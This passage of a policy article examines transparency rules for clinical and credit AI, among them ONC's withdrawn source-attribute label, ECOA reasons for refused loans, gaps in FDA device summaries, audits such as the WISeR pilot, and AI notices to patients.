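The office, then called ASTP/ONC, gave its reasons in the December proposal. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information while treating patients. ASTP/ONC (2025) added that after almost a year it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the label had led any hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients.

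It is easy to believe that a doctor on a night shift doesn't open a page of validation statistics. But the evidence for this came from a letter by the developers' own trade association, whose members would be spared the work. And a lack of public evidence means little where nobody has to publish any. Suppose the chance that some hospital committees were using the label was 50% to begin with. If they were using it, there might still be a 90% chance that nobody would have published evidence of it within a year. If they weren't, there would be no evidence for certain. Finding none then lowers the 50% only to

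0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

ONC could have settled the question by asking a sample of hospitals whether their purchasing or safety committees had used the label. Several commenters argued that these committees, not bedside clinicians, were its real readers.

When it introduced the label, ONC estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, assuming that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models. Eight months after the label became compulsory, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Disclosure evidently hadn't prompted them to switch quickly, but it may have been too early to tell, as hospitals can take longer than that to change software.

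The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure isn't comparable to the $3 billion. The savings estimate covers every change in the rule, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The $3 billion is an upper estimate for one disease and has not been observed in practice.

ASTP/ONC's complaint about uneven treatment is stronger. The office could impose duties only on developers of certified records software, while other companies selling similar AI tools to the same hospitals had no such duties. This put Epic and its direct competitors at a disadvantage and left hospitals with no label for many of the tools they used. A law covering every supplier would have solved both problems, but the office has no power to make one. The office also cited a January 2025 presidential order calling for agencies to withdraw rules that hinder American leadership in AI. It acknowledged,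 though, that it had first proposed the label more than six months before the earlier order that the president revoked.

### What replaces the label

Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again with every model update. A large hospital group can do this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one on staff who knows what to ask for.

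Contracts also duplicate work. If 500 hospitals each spend 40 hours getting answers from the same supplier, they spend 20,000 hours collecting the same facts. The answers will come in different formats, so a hospital can't easily compare two products. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians similarly objected that the burden of vetting AI would shift to them.

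Some commenters on HTI-5 feared that suppliers would sell the features they no longer have to provide as paid extras, and the same could happen to information about a model. ONC answers such complaints about the rule as a whole by saying that customers probably pay for the required features already, and may now be able to see what each one costs. But ONC doesn't expect prices to fall in its own analysis. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes the office's assumption that developers will spend the savings on new technology.

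The office has said it may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It hasn't said whether the rule would include a new label.

### Does Australia prohibit black-box AI in healthcare?

Prince and Savulescu, who defend black-box AI, note that regulators often restrict it. Their main example is Australia. They write that the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices there, defines black-box AI as insufficiently transparent, and that such AI therefore can't be approved for use in healthcare.

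This claim is too strong if "black box" means AI that lacks causal explanations, as it does in the rest of the article. Australian radiologists have for years used software from the Sydney company Annalise.ai to find abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is a deep neural network, and so a black box in this sense. A regulator that prohibited unexplained models could not have allowed it onto the market.

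The claim is more plausible if it is about evidence. Australian law requires the maker of a medical device to show that it is safe and performs as intended. The TGA can refuse a product if the maker won't disclose what data it used or how it tested the model, because an assessor would have no evidence to evaluate. The maker can fix this by handing over its documents, though no document would make the network itself transparent.

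If Australia banned every model with an unexplained mechanism, it would keep useful tools from patients, as Prince and Savulescu object. But a rule that keeps out models with undisclosed evidence is compatible with their view, because they hold that a black box must be accurate and reliable, which a regulator can't confirm without the test results.

### Why a refused borrower gets reasons

Unlike any medical rule described so far, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require an American lender who refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that he can ask for them. Saying that he failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

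With a readable score, a lender can work out the reasons by comparing the applicant with other people. Under the commentary, the comparison can be either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. The following invented example uses a pass mark of 100 points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
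| Payment history | 34 | 35 | 1 | 30 | −4 |
| Level of debt | 12 | 30 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 20 | 12 | 22 | 14 |
| Income | 24 | 20 | −4 | 21 | −3 |
| Total | 78 | 105 | 27 | 91 | 13 |

The applicant's main problem is his debt if he is compared with those who barely passed, but his short time in his job if he is compared with everyone. Both answers are legal and true, so even a fully readable score doesn't give one "real" reason. But the lender can show where the numbers came from in either case.

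A neural network has no column of points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP. The estimate also depends on the comparison group and can misdescribe the model. A misleading list of factors, which is a clinical risk in medicine, may also break the law in lending because the lender would be giving reasons it didn't actually use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2022 that a lender can't use the complexity or opacity of its algorithm as an excuse. Regulators can withdraw such statements, but the duty to give reasons is in the Act itself.

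A lender who wants to use a network can reduce the risk by testing each proposed reason on the model. If "too much debt" is supposed to be the main reason for a refusal, the lender can lower the debt in the application, change nothing else, and see whether the model approves it. The test isn't conclusive, because several factors may matter only in combination, but it identifies reasons that make no difference.

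A performance profile can't replace reasons here. Suppose a lender proves that its model correctly predicts repayment for 95% of applicants. An applicant it refused still can't tell whether his file contains someone else's unpaid loan. If the refusal letter cites a loan that isn't his, he can ask the lender to correct the record. He can also learn from the reasons what to change before he applies again, and he may decide to complain if they look like stand-ins for race or sex.

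A refusal letter with perfectly accurate reasons, in turn, doesn't show whether people with short job histories really default more often, so lenders need a profile as well. Doctors and patients usually both want a correct answer from a model, while a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests. Patients are in a similar position to the applicant when an algorithm helps decide whether their treatment is covered or which of them gets a scarce organ.

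### How much do developers disclose?

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happens once people start using their models.

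Part of the fall occurred because the index added harder questions and companies it had not scored before. The gap between IBM and xAI is more informative, because it shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. The index records whether a developer published an answer, not whether the model is good, so a developer could earn points by openly reporting poor results.

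The public record on medical devices has large gaps too. The FDA publishes a summary of each AI device it clears for sale. Eric Wu and colleagues read the summaries of 130 devices in 2021 and found that 93 did not report testing at more than one site. Of the 130 summaries, 59 did not state how many patients or images the test had included. If a chest X-ray network had learned to recognise its own hospital, a summary of tests at that hospital alone could still show excellent results.

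In 2024, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues reviewed the summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages, so a doctor usually could not have learned from a summary whether a device works for children or very old patients. In 2025, another group scored about 1,000 summaries on 17 items a buyer might want to know, and the average score was 3.3.

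The maker may have done a test even if the summary doesn't report it. The FDA sees a longer, confidential file, and its reviewers may have asked for the missing figures. That may be enough for the agency's own decision, but the hospital has to decide whether the device will work on its patients, and it can't use the confidential evidence to do so. Where the tests exist, publishing the numbers would take the maker very little work.

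### Trade secrets and misuse

Companies often say that they can't disclose more without giving away trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a network's weights or training details, but a poor one for withholding test results. A supplier that won't reveal how its model did on patients over 80, for example, is protecting its sales more than its technology. Drug companies keep parts of their manufacturing secret but still have to report how many patients in a trial got better.

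Training data is a harder case, since a company may have spent years assembling it. A hospital usually needs only a description of the data, such as that it came from 40,000 adults at three American hospitals between 2015 and 2019. A children's hospital can see from this description that it needs its own test, and a competitor can't use it to copy the model.

Courts can also examine trade secrets without making them public. A phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company that ran the check believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs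 the two sides' interests.

Disclosure can also help people misuse a model. A detailed account of how testers bypassed a chatbot's safeguards would help an attacker, and borrowers who know a lender's formula can adjust their finances to fit it. Hospitals rarely need this kind of detail. They do need to know that a model misses a third of asthma emergencies, and it is hard to see how anyone could use that to harm patients. For the few dangerous facts, a developer can give the full account to a regulator or an auditor and publish a shorter version.

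### Checking what developers report

A harder problem is that in nearly all these documents, a company is describing its own product. A standard form doesn't make the numbers correct, since a 31-item label for Epic's first sepsis model could have listed the same accuracy that Epic claimed.

Outside audits are the obvious remedy, and some have worked, such as the university hospitals' tests of Epic's models and ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

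Checking uncovered problems in WISeR, a recent six-state pilot in which Medicare pays companies to use AI in deciding whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Part of the companies' fee comes from the money saved when treatments are refused. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, Medicare's administrators sent demands for compliance to four of the six companies in the first three months and didn't announce it. The reasons included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

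In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. They therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). This shows that a patient's treatment often depended on the human review, though 58% is not quite an error rate, because a cautious system should pass every doubtful case to a person. People outside the programme know this only because the government kept records and the group sued for them.

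Audits also have weaknesses. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient. An audit covers only one version of a model, so it can be out of date within weeks. Even a careful auditor can measure the wrong thing, such as patients' costs instead of their illnesses. A hospital reading an audit should check who chose the test cases, which version the auditor tested, what counted as a correct answer, and whether the developer could have stopped publication.

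Even a good audit can't cover conditions at a hospital the auditor never visited. Now that the federal monitoring duty is ending, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record which alerts their staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. This log costs much less than a formal study. It doesn't reveal when the staff and the model make the same mistake, so someone also has to check a sample of cases where they agreed against the patients' later outcomes.

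### What are patients told?

Patients usually learn much less about a model than hospitals do. The 31 source attributes were for users of the records software, not for patients. Rules on telling patients vary by place and mostly require a notice that AI was involved.

Since January 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health to include a notice saying so and explain how to reach a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so a clinic that has a nurse check every AI draft could send them all without a notice. The exemption makes sense if nurses reliably catch mistakes, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestions, and the law doesn't require the clinic to measure how often its nurses correct the drafts. Since January 2026, Texas has had a broader rule that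 requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

The EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them. This duty also does not apply until December 2027. Like Article 86, it covers emergency triage but not ordinary AI medical devices.

Health leaders still disagree about whether hospitals should go further. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) presents a debate between a hospital group's chief health information officer, the head of a health company and a cardiologist at a federal research agency. One practical difficulty is that so much software now contains some AI that a notice on every form would soon mean as little to patients as website cookie banners.

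A bare notice also leaves out information a patient could use. The chemotherapy patient described earlier already knew that her doctors were using an AI system, but not how reliable it was for her cancer. None of the rules described here requires a hospital to tell her more, but a hospital with a good profile could tell her in two or three sentences how many patients like her the tests had included, how often the system had been wrong about them, and whether her doctor had reached the same conclusion without it. If the tests had included nobody like her, the hospital could say so.
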